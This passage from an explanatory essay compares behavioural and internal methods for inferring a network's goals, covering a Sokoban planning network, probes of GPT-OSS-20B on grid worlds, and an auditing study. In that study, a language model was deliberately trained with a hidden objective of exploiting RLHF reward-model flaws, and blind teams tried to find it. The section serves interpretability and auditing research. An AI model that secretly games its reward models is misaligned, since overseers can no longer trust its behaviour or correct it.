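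This was a single level, and the test required writing to the network's memory, so the inferred penalty per step may still predict behaviour well on ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the part of the network that estimates future reward does count the squares. They also call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning, and say that its learned value function differs from the training reward. The evidence for planning is strong, but the evidence for a value function is weaker because it depends on interpreting the route activity as value. They acknowledge that this activity doesn't behave like a typical value function.

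The mechanism also explains why the network could solve long zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but no larger, however much time it had. Activity faded along long routes, and multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25. It would have been hard to distinguish this fading from a weaker preference for distant targets using behaviour alone.

The network sometimes switches between boxes to save steps, and nobody knows what determines when. Moving the agent by one square can change the plan it follows for no apparent reason. The researchers also couldn't interpret 21 of the channels.

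### A language model's map of a grid

Arghal and colleagues combined the two approaches on a much larger network, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, giving it each grid world as text. Its accuracy fell as grids became larger and had more walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is some evidence that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental details.

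The useless key was an exception, and most of the model's wrong moves were towards it. The model collected it in 17% of runs. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71% against 76%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained keys and doors and stressed that the agent needs the key to open a door.

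To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained a probe to predict the contents of each square from activations recorded just before the model began its written reasoning. The probe was correct about 70% to 76% of the time. Its maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but were often wrong about walls. After the reasoning, the map was harder to read from the activations and the next move was easier.

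On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the grid decoded from the model. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion is plausible, but the figure needs a baseline. The share was highest, at 88%, in grids with few walls, where several moves are often optimal and a mistaken move can easily be optimal on the decoded map by chance. It was lowest, at 37%, in mazes with only one correct move per square. A decoded map that pointed at random to one of the three wrong moves would match a third of the mistakes there. Overall, 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. Some of the errors in the map therefore probably come from the probe and not the model.

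Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another. They used pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and therefore in the correct move. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did change it, but only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the answer. The maps came from tokens between these two places, so the experiment doesn't show that the model used the maps. The evidence from Sokoban is much stronger, because editing the decoded plan there changed what the network did.

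The probe could label a square as agent, goal, wall or open, but not as a key. The internal analysis therefore can't show whether the model placed some value on keys or just made a systematic error.

### Finding a planted objective

Researchers who train an objective into a model can test whether others can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward models used for RLHF, then asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

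This suggests that access helps, but not clearly that reading the weights does. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. A fairer comparison would give one team the weights without the data and another the data without the weights.

### What each approach needs and how it fails

| Approach | Needs | Can show | How it fails |
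|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring an objective from behaviour | Recordings, an optimality model, preferably several environments | What the behaviour serves, and how it should change in new conditions | Several objectives fit, or the assumed errors are wrong |
| Extracting an automaton or program | Many input sequences, usually with internal states | The rule that the network follows | The table becomes too large to read, and gives no purpose |
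| Fixed-point analysis | Weights and typical inputs | What the network stores and how it switches | The dynamics have too many dimensions to interpret |
| Probing | Activations, and labels for the information sought | That the information is present | The network may not use it |
| Editing activations | Write access, and a guess about where to edit | That a representation affects behaviour | The information is spread out, or the edit disrupts the network |

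There is a good case that behaviour is enough to infer a network's function. If, as Dennett held, an attribution is justified by the predictions it makes, then it should be tested by those predictions, and the explanation of pacing shows how much well-chosen behavioural experiments can reveal. Descriptions of a network's internals also depend on behaviour for much of their meaning. Bush and colleagues could label a square "box pushed left" only after watching what the agent went on to do. The weights also leave some ambiguities unresolved. In the Sokoban network, some channels signal a planned move with negative activity, so whether an analyst describes the network as picking the "highest" or the "lowest" option depends partly on their choice of sign.

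The case against relying on behaviour alone concerns conditions in which nobody has observed the network. Bellot and colleagues proved that an agent's past behaviour can leave its next choice undetermined even when its goal is known. In the networks above, researchers used the mechanism to predict things that ordinary behaviour didn't suggest, such as the drifting memory, the indifference to feedback and the choice of the longer route. They confirmed the drifting memory and the choice of the longer route. Records of inputs and outputs from normal operation could not have ruled out the alternatives.

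Knowing a network's mechanism therefore helps most when an analyst wants to know where an attribution will fail, provided that interventions have confirmed the mechanism. In late 2026, confirming a mechanism this way is still hard for large models. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B has more than 15,000 times as many. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the most detailed explanations of language models apply to particular prompts, whereas an analysis of weights covers every input. The field also still lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation, as Sun and Toneva complain. Researchers can often identify what a language model represents about its task, but they appear not to have identified a general objective from a language model's weights.
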